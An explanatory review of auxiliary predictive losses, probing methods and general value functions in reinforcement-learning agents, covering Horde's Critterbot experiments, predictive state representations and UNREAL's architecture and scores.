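# Auxiliary predictive losses and general value functions as sources of world knowledge in reinforcement-learning agents

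## Reward, prediction and what it means to decode knowledge from a network

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Most agents in current research are neural networks, and their designers often add an extra training objective, called an auxiliary loss, that trains the network to predict something, such as the next few camera images, a future sensor reading or its own later internal activity. Researchers can often read facts about the environment out of the inner layers of such networks, such as where the ball is in a video game, although nobody labelled those facts for the agent. This may be due to the extra predictions, the reward or the input itself, and distinguishing these explanations requires careful definitions and controls.

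### The agent and its reward

At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a number r, the reward. The environment's dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five squares with a charger on square 5. The state is the square it stands on, the actions are left and right, and the reward is 1 when it reaches the charger and 0 otherwise.

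The agent's goal is reward over the long run, and the usual measure of that is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. With γ = 0.9 and a robot that always goes right, square 4 has value 1, square 3 has value 0.9 and square 2 has value 0.81.

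The robot starts out ignorant of these numbers and has to estimate them. Temporal-difference learning does this by correcting each estimate towards the one that follows it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is a small step size. Suppose the current estimates are 0.50 for square 3 and 0.80 for square 4, and the robot moves from 3 to 4 without receiving a reward. The new target for square 3 is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, which is 0.22 above the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.522, so the robot learned something about reward even though it received none on that step.

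An agent that learns only a policy, a value function or both is model-free. A model-based agent also has a component that predicts the next state and reward for a candidate action, which it uses to compare courses of action before acting. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, does this by running a tree search over a learned model. The label "model-free" describes only how an agent was built, not what training may have produced inside its network.

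So far the robot could see which square it was on. Under partial observation it receives only an observation that depends on the state, perhaps a sensor that reports whether a wall is directly ahead. Several squares then look alike, and the robot has to work out its position from what it saw and did earlier. Some designers feed the network its last few observations together. Others use a recurrent network, which carries activations forward from step to step. The activations in which the network summarises what it has observed so far are its hidden state. (The term has nothing to do with the parts of the environment that the agent cannot see, though some papers use it for those.)

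### One network, two losses

A typical agent with an auxiliary loss has a shared trunk and several output heads:

```
observation → shared layers (θ) → hidden state h → policy head


→ value head


→ auxiliary head (ψ)
```

Training minimises a combined loss:

L = L_RL + λ·L_aux

The loss L_RL comes from the reward, the auxiliary loss L_aux measures the error of the extra prediction, and the weight λ sets how much that error counts. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form, which has a separate weight for each auxiliary task. They warn that no theory guarantees a benefit to the main task and that the weights need tuning.

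Training changes every weight in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The auxiliary head's own weights ψ receive a gradient only from L_aux, while the shared layers receive the sum ∂L_RL/∂θ + λ·∂L_aux/∂θ. Until the robot first reaches the charger, all its rewards are 0. If its value estimates also started at 0, its temporal-difference errors are 0 and the reward contributes nothing to the sum. A head that predicts the next observation makes errors from the first step, so if its gradient on some shared weight is 0.4 and λ is 0.5, that weight receives 0.2, all of it from the prediction. Later the reward's gradient on the same weight might be −0.3. The two terms then have opposite signs and sum to −0.1.

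A stop-gradient blocks one of these paths. If it sits between the hidden state and the auxiliary head, the head still learns, perhaps very well, but only the reward trains the shared layers. If it sits in front of the policy and value heads, only the auxiliary loss trains the shared layers. Echchahed and Castro mention an agent of this second kind, whose network learned useful representations from predictions of randomly chosen features while a stop-gradient blocked the main loss. Whether a prediction head shapes the shared layers therefore depends on where its gradients go.

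A value estimate is a prediction of future reward, and the temporal-difference error measures how far off that prediction was. A general value function has the same form but can predict any signal in place of reward. An agent trained on reward alone can therefore still learn to predict. A reward-only agent is one whose network is shaped only by losses derived from the task reward, including the loss for its value estimate. An agent that learns a policy directly without estimating values, as in the older REINFORCE method, comes closer to learning without prediction.

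The main difference is in what the network has to predict. A value is a single number, and different states can share it. If a second charger is placed on square 1 and the robot heads for the nearer one, squares 2 and 4 have the same value, so training the value head doesn't require the network to tell them apart. Training the policy head does, because the best move is left from one square and right from the other. Training on reward can therefore require distinctions that predicting value alone does not, but only those that matter for collecting reward. To predict a camera image, the network must also track the colour of the walls if it changes.

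### What a probe measures

A probe is a small model trained to read a known fact out of a network's frozen hidden state. The experimenter runs the finished agent, saves the activations and the true answer at each step, fits the probe on some of these pairs and tests it on the rest. The probe is usually linear, so it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and pick the largest. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, built a probing benchmark from 22 Atari games. The games' source code showed which bytes of the console's memory held values such as the player's and ball's positions, and those bytes supplied the true answers. Each probe learned from 35,000 frames, and none of its gradients reached the network under study.

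A probe's accuracy should be compared with that of always guessing the most common answer. If the ball is in the left half of the screen in 70% of frames, a probe that always answers "left" is right 70% of the time. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) therefore reports how much of the possible improvement over this baseline a probe achieves, (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority), where "majority" is the baseline accuracy. In this example, an accuracy of 85% gives a score of 0.5. States are also easier to guess when the agent visits only a few of them, so Allchin runs the probes on data from random play as well.

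A probe can aim at three quite different things. It may look for the current state, such as the square the robot is on. It may look for future states under the agent's own policy, such as the square the robot will reach four steps from now, given how it acts. Or it may look for the full dynamics, which cover what would follow every action in every state, including actions the agent never takes. People slide easily from one of these to another, and a little algebra shows why they shouldn't. The next state under a policy has probability

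P^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

If four actions exist and the policy always picks the same one in a given state, the terms for the other three are zero. A network could represent P^π perfectly and contain no information about what those three actions would do in that state.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed an agent for its own future in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, linear probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. These labels are known only once the episode is over. Probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the raw board. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) uses much the same labels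 on levels that call for long plans. In both papers, the probes decode what the agent is going to do, not what every other push would do.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that helps to keep this straight. The world w reaches the network through sensors, α, and the first layers, f₁, turn the input into a hidden state. The hidden state contains a world model if two simple functions exist, φ and g, such that

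φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

In words, describing the world directly with φ gives the same answer as passing it through the sensors, the network and the probe g. Their criteria cover only the state, with the effects of actions left to future work. A robot whose hidden state holds a clean map of the corridor therefore satisfies them even if its network doesn't encode what the action "left" does.

They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same result, and as "emergent" only if no simple function of the output does. The second condition matters for auxiliary losses because, if a head has to output the next state, finding that state one layer earlier is hardly surprising. The same probe score would be more surprising in an agent trained only on reward.

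### Four explanations of a successful probe

Suppose an agent trained with both losses has a hidden state from which a probe reads the ball's position, well above the majority floor. Any of these could be the reason:

- the auxiliary loss put the information there;
- the reward did, through the policy and value heads;
- the input and the architecture carry it, so that a network with random weights would hold it too;
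- the probe learned the task itself, from raw material that the network had never organised in that way.

More than one can be true at once, so the useful question is how much each contributes.

An ablation tests the auxiliary loss by training the agent again without it and probing both versions. The two versions should earn about the same reward, because a better player sees different states and has had different reward gradients, and either could change the probe score. Allchin reports a nearly matched pair on a task where the agent has to track a five-state counter it cannot see. An extra input symbol identified the counter's state one time in ten and was noise otherwise. Agents that also learned to predict this symbol reached 0.93 of the best achievable success rate, and their probes scored 47 percentage points above the majority floor. Without the prediction loss, the figures were 0.90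 and 38 points. The loss raised the probe score, but most of the decodable state was there without it. The ablation does not show how much of those 38 points came from the reward and how much from the extra symbol.

An untrained network serves as the control for what the input and the architecture contribute to a probe's score. On Breakout, Anand and colleagues got a probe F1 score (which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1) of 0.51 from a convolutional network with random weights, against 0.17 for always giving the most common answer. Random filters still respond differently when the ball moves, and a linear probe can use the difference. Anand and colleagues' best label-free training method reached 0.88, so the random network already achieved nearly half of that method's improvement over the 0.17 baseline. On Freeway, the random network scored 0.50 and a trained autoencoder,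 a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, scored 0.01, so training can also discard information.

Partial observation does not remove the problem, because an agent that sees its last few frames together may still receive much of the state in its input. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings from a single sensor contain a faithful image of an n-dimensional system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test, with re-initialised weights as the null hypothesis. The p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of random networks and k is the number that score at least as well as the trained one. If none of 19 random networks scores as well as the trained one, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

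These two controls together also give the fairest test of what the reward contributes. If a probe scores clearly better on an agent trained only on reward than on an untrained copy of that agent, using the same data, training on reward accounts for the difference.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes trained to read parts of speech from a network's representation of each word. Its control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. No network could have learned these tags beforehand, so a probe that gets them right has memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its accuracy on parts of speech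 is practically the same as the linear probe's, but its low selectivity makes that accuracy poor evidence about the representation. For a game-playing agent, the counterpart would be a fixed random label for each distinct screen.

Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. Hewitt and Liang found that the first layer of the language model they studied had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Anyone comparing agents with and without an auxiliary loss should be wary of accuracy gaps that small. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controlled baselines but objects to control tasks because they make "love" always a noun or always a verb. The paper argues that the ideal model for such a task would only memorise, which makes the task an odd baseline for real language. Low selectivity leaves it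 unclear what the probe has exploited, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, but it does not prove that the information is absent.

Intervening on the activations tests whether the agent's behaviour depends on what the probe reads. This matters for the reward explanation because reward shapes the shared layers only through the policy and value heads, so information that reward put there should usually affect what those heads output. Bush and colleagues built Sokoban levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's own weight vectors to the activations, marking the short route as squares the agent would never enter and the start of the long route as its next step. With this change in the network's third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time. With vectors of similar size from randomly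 initialised probes, it did so 27.8% of the time, with a very wide spread between runs. For pushing a box the long way round, the figures were 80.6% with the trained probe's vectors and 4.1% with the random ones.

A successful intervention is much stronger evidence than a probe score, because a direction that was only an artifact of the probe would be unlikely to steer the agent so precisely. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same fact in a second place that the edit missed. Even a successful intervention doesn't show where the information came from. A policy trained on reward can come to rely on features that an auxiliary loss supplied, and testing for this requires retraining the agent without that loss.

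## Knowledge as predictions: general value functions and the Horde robot experiments

An agent's value estimate is knowledge only about its future reward. Richard Sutton has long argued that the rest of an agent's knowledge could also take the form of value estimates. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) built a robot system on this idea. They started from a trade-off between how much a representation can express and how easily it can be learned. Formal logic can express almost any fact, but programs struggle to learn logical facts from raw sensor data. Differential equations and tables of state transitions are easier to learn, but they don't directly express even simple facts, such as that a robot will bump into a wall within a few seconds if it keeps going.

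Value functions seemed to offer both. Sutton and colleagues treat a value function as a precise question (how much reward will follow from here under this policy?) and the agent's approximate value function as its answer. The answer is accurate to the extent that it matches the true value function. Nobody has to supply labels, because later reward is evidence about the right answer. They proposed keeping this arrangement but allowing any signal to take the place of reward.

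### General value functions

A general value function, or GVF, depends on four functions, which Sutton and colleagues call its question functions:

- π, the policy that the question assumes;
- r, the signal to add up, which later papers call the cumulant;
- γ, the probability that the prediction continues after the agent arrives in a given state;
- z, a final amount to add when the prediction ends.

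If the prediction ends at step T, the total is

G = r(S₁) + r(S₂) + … + r(S_T) + z(S_T)

The GVF is the expected total when the agent starts in state s, takes action a and follows π from then on:

q(s, a; π, γ, r, z) = E[G | S₀ = s, A₀ = a, then π until γ ends the prediction]

An ordinary value function is the special case in which r, γ and z come from the task. A constant γ of 0.9 means the prediction has a 10% chance of ending at each step, which gives the same expected total as discounting by 0.9. The agent carries on when the prediction ends. In a race, for instance, the racer's spouse may care more about when the racer comes home for dinner than about when the race finishes, and γ can be set to end the prediction at the racer's return.

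Many everyday questions fit this form:

| Question | π | r | γ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long until I hit something? | always drive forward | 1 per step | 0 when the front proximity reading passes a threshold, otherwise 1 | 0 |
| How long do I need to stop? | always brake | 1 per step | 0 when the wheels have almost stopped, otherwise 1 | 0 |
| How many more moves will this game last? | the player's own policy | 1 per move | 0 at the end of the game, otherwise 1 | 0 |
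| How warm will my motor be when I reach the light? | current behaviour | 0 | 0 when the light sensor saturates, otherwise 0.95 | motor temperature |

The motor question comes from *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, by Modayil, White and colleagues. The question's γ of 0.95 also ends the prediction after about two seconds on average, even if the robot hasn't reached the light.

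In the earlier example of the robot in a five-square corridor, let a move onto square 5 count as hitting something, and let the policy π be to always go right. The first action a can be anything, and the robot follows π only from the next step. From square 2, going right first reaches square 5 in three steps, so q = 3. Going left first takes one step to square 1 and then four more to square 5, so q = 5.

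GVFs can also express part of the environment's dynamics. If r is 1 in one particular state and 0 elsewhere, and γ and z are always 0, then q(s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to that state. Whether longer-horizon predictions also determine the dynamics is a separate mathematical question.

### States made of predictions

Ten years before Horde, Littman, Sutton and Singh, in *Predictive Representations of State*, had used predictions for a different purpose, to describe the agent's current state. They defined a test as a sequence of actions together with observations that might follow them. A test's prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. A set of tests forms a predictive state representation if their probabilities are enough to calculate the probability of every other test.

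One example is a row of five states. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the far right. The agent observes a 1 if it resets when already on the far right, and a 0 otherwise. Just after a reset, the probability that another reset gives a 1 is 1. After one or two floats that probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it falls slowly towards 0.2 with more floats. An agent that remembers only a fixed number of past steps can't always work out this probability, because its last reset may have been too long ago to remember.

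Two predictions are always enough to identify the agent's place in the sequence: the probability of a 1 from resetting now, and the probability of a 1 from floating once and then resetting. The pair is (1, 0.5) straight after a reset, (0.5, 0.5) after one float and (0.5, 0.375) after two.

Littman and colleagues proved that any environment with a finite hidden-state model has a linear representation of this kind, with no more tests than the smallest such model has states. An agent that accurately predicts the results of the right tests therefore has all the information about the current state that is relevant to future observations. However, the proof constructs the tests from a complete model of the environment, and Littman and colleagues left the problem of learning them from data to later work.

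Sutton and Tanner's *TD Networks* offered one way to learn such predictions. Each unit in a TD network makes a prediction, and its target can be another unit's next prediction. If unit 1 predicts a sensor's next reading and unit 2 predicts unit 1's next output, unit 2 predicts the sensor two steps ahead. The links that define these targets form the question network, and a separate answer network computes the predictions. On a walk along seven states, a TD network learned to predict the results of short action sequences. With 200 steps of training data, it got 0.14% of these predictions wrong, while a method that learned only from complete sequences got 11.69% wrong.

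In a harder version, Sutton and Tanner hid the state number, so the agent could see only whether it was at one of the ends. The network received its own previous predictions as inputs, and its errors approached zero. It did less well on some other problems with hidden states, and neither approach caught on. Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues (2018), in *General Value Function Networks*, attribute this to complex training algorithms that don't work well in practice. Horde kept the questions and answers but did not use predictions as the agent's state.

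### Demons and off-policy learning

Horde consists of many small learners, which Sutton and colleagues call demons. Each demon has its own question functions and learns to approximate the GVF they define. A prediction demon has a given target policy, such as always driving forward. A control demon's policy is to take the action with the highest current estimate, so it learns to maximise its signal as well as predict it.

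Demons can also use each other's predictions. One demon could learn how likely the robot is to bump into something within a few seconds of moving randomly, which is roughly what "near an obstacle" means. Another could use that prediction as its z, and so learn whether following a wall to its end leads the robot near an obstacle.

A robot can follow only one policy at a time, even if it has thousands of demons with different ones. Its behaviour, b, will match a given demon's π only now and then, and rarely for more than a few steps. An on-policy learner could learn only when the robot happened to follow π until the prediction ended. Off-policy learning can also use the brief periods when b matches π. If the robot drives forward for half a second and then turns, a demon whose policy is to drive forward can learn from that half second.

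Ordinary temporal-difference learning can become unstable here, because it has to generalise between states while learning about a policy that the robot isn't following. Horde instead used GQ(λ), which Maei and Sutton introduced in *GQ(lambda)* (2010) as a step towards a universal algorithm for learning knowledge from experience. Each demon's estimate is a weighted sum, q̂(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a), in which the features φ are a long list of 0s and 1s that encode the sensor readings and the action. At each step, GQ(λ) does the following:

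1. It averages the features of all the possible next actions, weighted by their probabilities under π. The result, φ̄, doesn't depend on what the robot does next.
2. It computes the error δ = r(s′) + (1 − γ(s′))z(s′) + γ(s′)θᵀφ̄ − θᵀφ(s, a).
3. It updates the trace e, a fading record of recently active features. It multiplies the old trace by γ(s)λ·π(s, a)/b(s, a) and adds the current features.
4. It changes θ by α(δe − γ(s′)(1 − λ)(wᵀe)φ̄), where w is a second set of weights.
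5. It adjusts w, which learns to estimate δ from the features, so that the correction in step 4 keeps learning stable.

Suppose the corridor demon estimates 2.0 steps for going right from square 2 and 1.6 from square 3. When the robot moves right from square 2 to square 3, δ = 1 + 1.6 − 2.0 = 0.6, so the estimate for square 2 rises.

The ratio π/b corrects for the difference between the demon's policy π and the policy b that the robot follows. If the robot picks one of three actions at random and the demon's policy is always to go forward, the ratio is 3 for a forward step and 0 for anything else. A turn therefore erases the old trace, so later events don't affect the estimates for what the robot did before it turned. The computation per step grows only linearly with the number of features, and Sutton and colleagues ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops.

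### The Critterbot experiments

The Critterbot was a comma-shaped robot on three wheels, with sensors for light, heat, infrared light, magnetic fields and sound, and readings from its own motors. In the simplest experiment, the robot cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting. A single demon learned to predict how many time steps the robot would take to reach a wall if it drove forward. The demon's only input was the front infrared sensor, whose range the experimenters divided into 26 regions. Its predictions closely matched the actual times in the three regions that Sutton and colleagues plotted.

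Another demon learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning. It first learned the time on carpet, then adapted when the experimenters suspended the robot in the air, and again when they put it down on a wood floor. This shows that the demon could adapt to change, but not that it had learned how stopping time depends on the surface. Its only input was wheel speed, divided into eight ranges, so it could not store separate stopping times for carpet and wood, and learning in each new condition overwrote the previous prediction.

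The test of off-policy learning had eight control demons, each learning to maximise a different sensor reading. For 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each, the robot chose randomly between rotating right, rotating left and stopping, with a bias towards repeating its last action. From time to time the experimenters switched learning off, let one demon control the robot for 250 steps and measured the demon's performance. All eight learned to perform nearly as well as possible. The demon for wheel speed made the robot spin continuously, and one of the demons for infrared readings turned it until the sensor beside its tail gave the highest reading.

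In separate runs, a single demon that controlled the robot while it learned became similarly competent after about 25,000 steps. Training eight demons this way would take about 200,000 steps, so learning in parallel from random behaviour halved the driving needed. The reduction could be much larger with more demons, since adding demons requires no extra driving.

In the last experiment, a control demon learned to seek light. The robot first wandered around its pen for 61,200 steps, or about eight and a half hours, choosing at random among 27 combinations of wheel speeds. The demon learned from two passes over the recorded data, which contained no demonstrations of light-seeking. When the experimenters put the robot in the middle of the pen, facing away from the lamp, it typically turned at once and drove to the light.

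These experiments are good evidence that a robot can learn useful predictions and skills from undirected experience. They are weaker evidence that the approach scales, because each experiment used its own features, settings and behaviour. Sutton and colleagues also did not show how an agent would use a large amount of such knowledge, which they call an important limitation.

### Thousands of predictions and a thousand policies

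Modayil and colleagues tested whether the approach could scale while the robot followed a single policy. As it drove along the walls of its pen, the robot learned 2,160 predictions at once and updated them ten times a second. The predictions covered all 53 sensor readings and several hundred of the robot's input features, at timescales from 0.1 to 8 seconds. The researchers call this continual short-range prediction "nexting". All the predictions used the same 6,065 features and learning settings, and each round of updates took 55 milliseconds on a laptop.

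The errors are scaled so that always guessing the average outcome scores 1 and a perfect prediction scores 0. The errors for all 2,160 predictions ended below 1, with much of the improvement in the first 30 minutes. For one light sensor, the predictions were nearly as accurate as the features allowed, and they beat a model that used the sensor's last 300 readings. But all the predictions were about what would happen if the robot kept following walls, so they describe the dynamics under that one policy (P^π) and don't cover the effects of actions the policy would never take in a given state.

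In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012), a robot moved at random while learning 795 predictions about other policies, one for each combination of 53 sensors, three timescales and five policies, such as always driving forward. Every few seconds it stopped moving at random and followed one of the five policies, so that the researchers could compare the predictions with the actual outcomes. The average error was below 1 at the end. Some predictions had diverged in earlier runs with more aggressive learning settings, so stability still depended on those settings.

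These tests took half of the robot's 7.3 hours and don't scale, so White and colleagues dropped them for a final experiment with 1,000 predictions about 1,000 randomly generated policies. Checking a single two-second prediction properly would have taken more than 30 seconds of driving. Instead, they tracked learning with an estimate of the projected Bellman error, which measures how much each prediction disagrees with its own later predictions, counting only the part of the difference that the features can represent. The error curves showed clear learning progress within the real-time limit, but a low projected Bellman error doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. By the original definition, an answer is true if it matches what would actually happen, and White and colleagues didn't measure that directly for these 1,000 policies.

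### Is an accurate prediction knowledge?

Philosophers have traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) set belief aside and accept that accuracy can stand in for truth, but they argue that accuracy alone doesn't provide justification. A predictor that outputs random numbers will sometimes be exactly right, but its correct predictions aren't knowledge. One could require accuracy over a longer period, but would then have to choose the period and which states count.

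A prediction can be accurate in one set of states and not in another, and Kearney and Pilarski argue that nothing in the world makes one of these sets the right one for judging its reliability. They illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A driver sees a real barn and correctly takes it for one, unaware that most of the "barns" nearby are painted fronts. The driver is reliable about this barn but would often be wrong about others in the district.

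In one practical example, two predictors learned the same GVF, about the elbow angle of a robot arm over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. They differed only in their features. One predictor's output rose before the angle rose and fell before it fell. The other's output followed the current angle, so it wasn't predicting anything, yet it had the lower error throughout.

Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, found that this kind of mistake can spread to other predictions. Their agent moved around a walled pen in the video game Minecraft, with a touch sensor and a view of the scene. One GVF predicted whether the agent would touch something if it reached out. Two others took this prediction as their cumulant and predicted whether the agent could touch something after turning left or right. The researchers compared a touch predictor that had detailed features with one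 whose only feature was always 1. The second predictor's estimate could only drift up while the agent was touching a wall and down afterwards.

The useless predictor had the lower error, but predictions that depended on it were badly wrong. The left-side prediction still indicated a wall even as the agent turned away from it. This experiment measured error with another estimate of the projected Bellman error, the quantity White and colleagues had used for their thousand policies. A predictor with very poor features can have a low projected Bellman error, because this measure penalises only mistakes that the features could correct. The thousand-policy result is therefore much weaker evidence of knowledge than the driving tests with five policies.

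Defenders of the thesis can reasonably reply that the original definition compares an answer with the true value function, which does rise before its signal. Given enough data, a perfect answer would have a lower error than one that merely follows the signal. The elbow example shows that average error can rank two imperfect answers in the wrong order, which is a problem with the measurement rather than the definition. But the practical problem remains, because a robot has to choose between imperfect answers using only its own data.

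Kearney and colleagues suggest making that choice by learning a separate step size for each feature and then looking for features with large weights and small step sizes, a sign that the feature matters and that learning has settled. This measure separated the good touch predictor from the useless one, which is promising, though the test used only one very simple world.

A defender could also say that knowledge doesn't have to be useful, since plenty of true facts are of no use to anyone. That seems right insofar as the thesis is about what knowledge is. But its supporters also want predictions to guide action, and the evidence for that is mostly small demonstrations. Günther, Ady and colleagues (2019), in a paper on learning rates for a prosthetic arm's predictions, describe a robot with few sensors that used a predicted collision to take evasive action before the impact. Modayil and colleagues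 predicted which joint of a robotic training arm its user would move next. They projected that offering the joints in the predicted order would cut the time spent switching between them to 8.49 minutes, from 9.98 with the best fixed order. In both cases people had decided what to predict and how to use the predictions.

Sutton still holds the central claim. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he described knowledge as "statements about the stream" of an agent's sensations, actions and rewards, which the agent can test against that stream. He comes close to answering the barn puzzle in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He argues there that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge can only be approximate and should keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. On this view, the agent's own situation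 determines which states count, but its knowledge becomes local and temporary, like the Critterbot's stopping times.

Sutton's current proposal also goes well beyond a large collection of GVFs. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of his 2025 NeurIPS talk, describes an agent that plans with a learned model, continually constructs new features and sets itself subtasks based on them. The name stands for "options and knowledge", where an option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. According to The Tech (2026), he told an MIT audience that the agent must discover its abstractions as it runs because the world is too big for its designers to build them in.

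This is still a research plan, but if it worked, it would answer the complaint that people choose the predictions. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said that nobody in the field had yet learned a model and then planned with it. MuZero looks like a counterexample, and his co-founder Khurram Javed narrowed the claim to models whose abstractions the system discovered for itself.

### Separate answers over fixed features

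Horde used fixed features and had no hidden layers that learned, so its experiments don't show how learning to predict affects a network's hidden layers. The experimenters set the features in advance by tile coding, which divides the range of a sensor, or of several sensors together, into overlapping sets of intervals and outputs a 1 for each interval that contains the current reading. Every demon in an experiment used the same features φ and learned only its own weights θ.

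In effect, a stop-gradient separated the features from every prediction, so a probe on φ would get the same score on the same data before and after training, however much the demons had learned. Horde's knowledge was in the weights θ and the predictions they produced.

Fixed features also limit the predictions, because a demon can't predict different outcomes for two situations that have the same features φ, as the stopping demon's trouble with floors shows. Günther and colleagues point out that no single set of features will suit every prediction in a Horde. White and colleagues drew the architecture with the previous step's predictions fed back in as extra inputs, which would give the robot a kind of predictive state. In their robot experiments, though, the features came only from the sensors.

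Schlegel and colleagues later trained a recurrent network in which each hidden unit had to be a GVF's prediction, and the network used these predictions to update its state at the next step. It was less sensitive than ordinary recurrent networks to how many steps back in time the training gradients reached, and in many cases one step was enough. The choice of GVFs affected both how well the network learned and how accurate it became.

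This network's learned hidden state contains predictions because the training loss required each unit to be one. An auxiliary loss acts less directly. In UNREAL, a DeepMind agent, the extra value functions share layers with the policy, so their gradients can change the features that the policy uses without requiring any one unit to represent something specific.

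## Score comparisons for agents that learn extra value functions: UNREAL and random predictions

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) introduced UNREAL in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* and judged its extra value functions by whether the agent scored higher with them. These functions serve only to train the shared layers, since UNREAL does not use their outputs when it acts.

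### How UNREAL works

UNREAL adds three training tasks to A3C, a standard agent of the time. A3C runs parallel copies of the agent (32 here) that all update one set of weights. Each copy passes an 84 × 84 colour image through a convolutional network and then an LSTM, a recurrent network that also receives the previous action and the latest reward. The policy and value heads are linear functions of the LSTM's output, which is the agent's hidden state.

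The value head learns to predict the rewards of the next 20 steps plus its own estimate for the state that follows. The policy head learns to favour actions that led to more reward than the value head had estimated. The A3C loss also favours randomness in the policy, so the agent keeps trying different actions. UNREAL keeps the last 2,000 steps in a replay buffer and trains the three extra tasks on sequences from it.

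The main addition is pixel control. It divides the central 80 × 80 pixels of the image into a 20 × 20 grid of cells. The cumulant for each cell is the average absolute change in its pixels since the previous frame. For every cell and every action, the network estimates the largest discounted sum of changes that the agent could bring about after taking that action. In Horde's terms, these are 400 control demons. Each learns by Q-learning, which minimises

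L_Q⁽ᶜ⁾ = E[(R⁽ᶜ⁾ + γⁿ max Q⁽ᶜ⁾(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q⁽ᶜ⁾(s, a; θ))²]

Here R⁽ᶜ⁾ is the discounted change in cell c over the next n steps, s′ is the state after those steps, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and θ⁻ is an earlier copy of the weights. Suppose n is 2, γ is 0.9, the cell changes by 0.2 and then by 0.1, and the highest estimate in s′ is 0.5. The target is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.695, so the update would raise an estimate of 0.6. Q-learning is off-policy, so the agent never has to follow any of these 400 policies.

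In reward prediction, the network receives three consecutive frames and classifies the next reward as positive, negative or zero. Rewards are rare in many games, so UNREAL draws half of these sequences from the ones that lead to a reward. Training the value head on this skewed sample would make its estimates far too high, but the reward predictor can be trained on it safely because it isn't used to choose actions. Value replay trains the value head again on stored sequences sampled without the skew.

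The full loss is

L_UNREAL = L_A3C + λ_VR·L_VR + λ_PC·Σ_c L_Q⁽ᶜ⁾ + λ_RP·L_RP

where VR, PC and RP stand for value replay, pixel control and reward prediction. The weights λ_VR and λ_RP were 1, while λ_PC was much smaller and varied between runs. The parts differ in which shared layers they train:

| Part | What it learns | Data | Shared layers it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | policy and value | current experience | convolutional network and LSTM |
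| Pixel control | largest achievable change in each cell | replay | convolutional network and LSTM |
| Reward prediction | sign of the next reward | replay, half of it with rewards | convolutional network only |
| Value replay | value | replay | convolutional network and LSTM |

Reward prediction and value replay both take their targets from the task reward, so A3C with just these two additions would still learn only from reward. Only pixel control trains UNREAL's network on a different signal.

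### UNREAL's scores and ablations

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D platform with mazes, fruit collecting and laser tag. On a scale where 100% matches an expert human, UNREAL averaged 87% and A3C 54%. The paper describes this as more than double, which is true of the median (92% against 45%) but not of the mean. UNREAL also needed only about a tenth as many steps as A3C to reach A3C's best score. These averages come from each agent's best three runs. Across all the settings tried, UNREAL was less sensitive to the learning rate and to how strongly training encouraged random actions.

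On 57 Atari games, UNREAL averaged 880% of expert human performance. The median was 250%, so a few games with very high scores account for much of that average. Both results were records in 2016 but are now mainly of historical interest. UNREAL's gain over A3C was much less impressive on Atari than on Labyrinth, and *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2021) calls the Atari gain only marginal.

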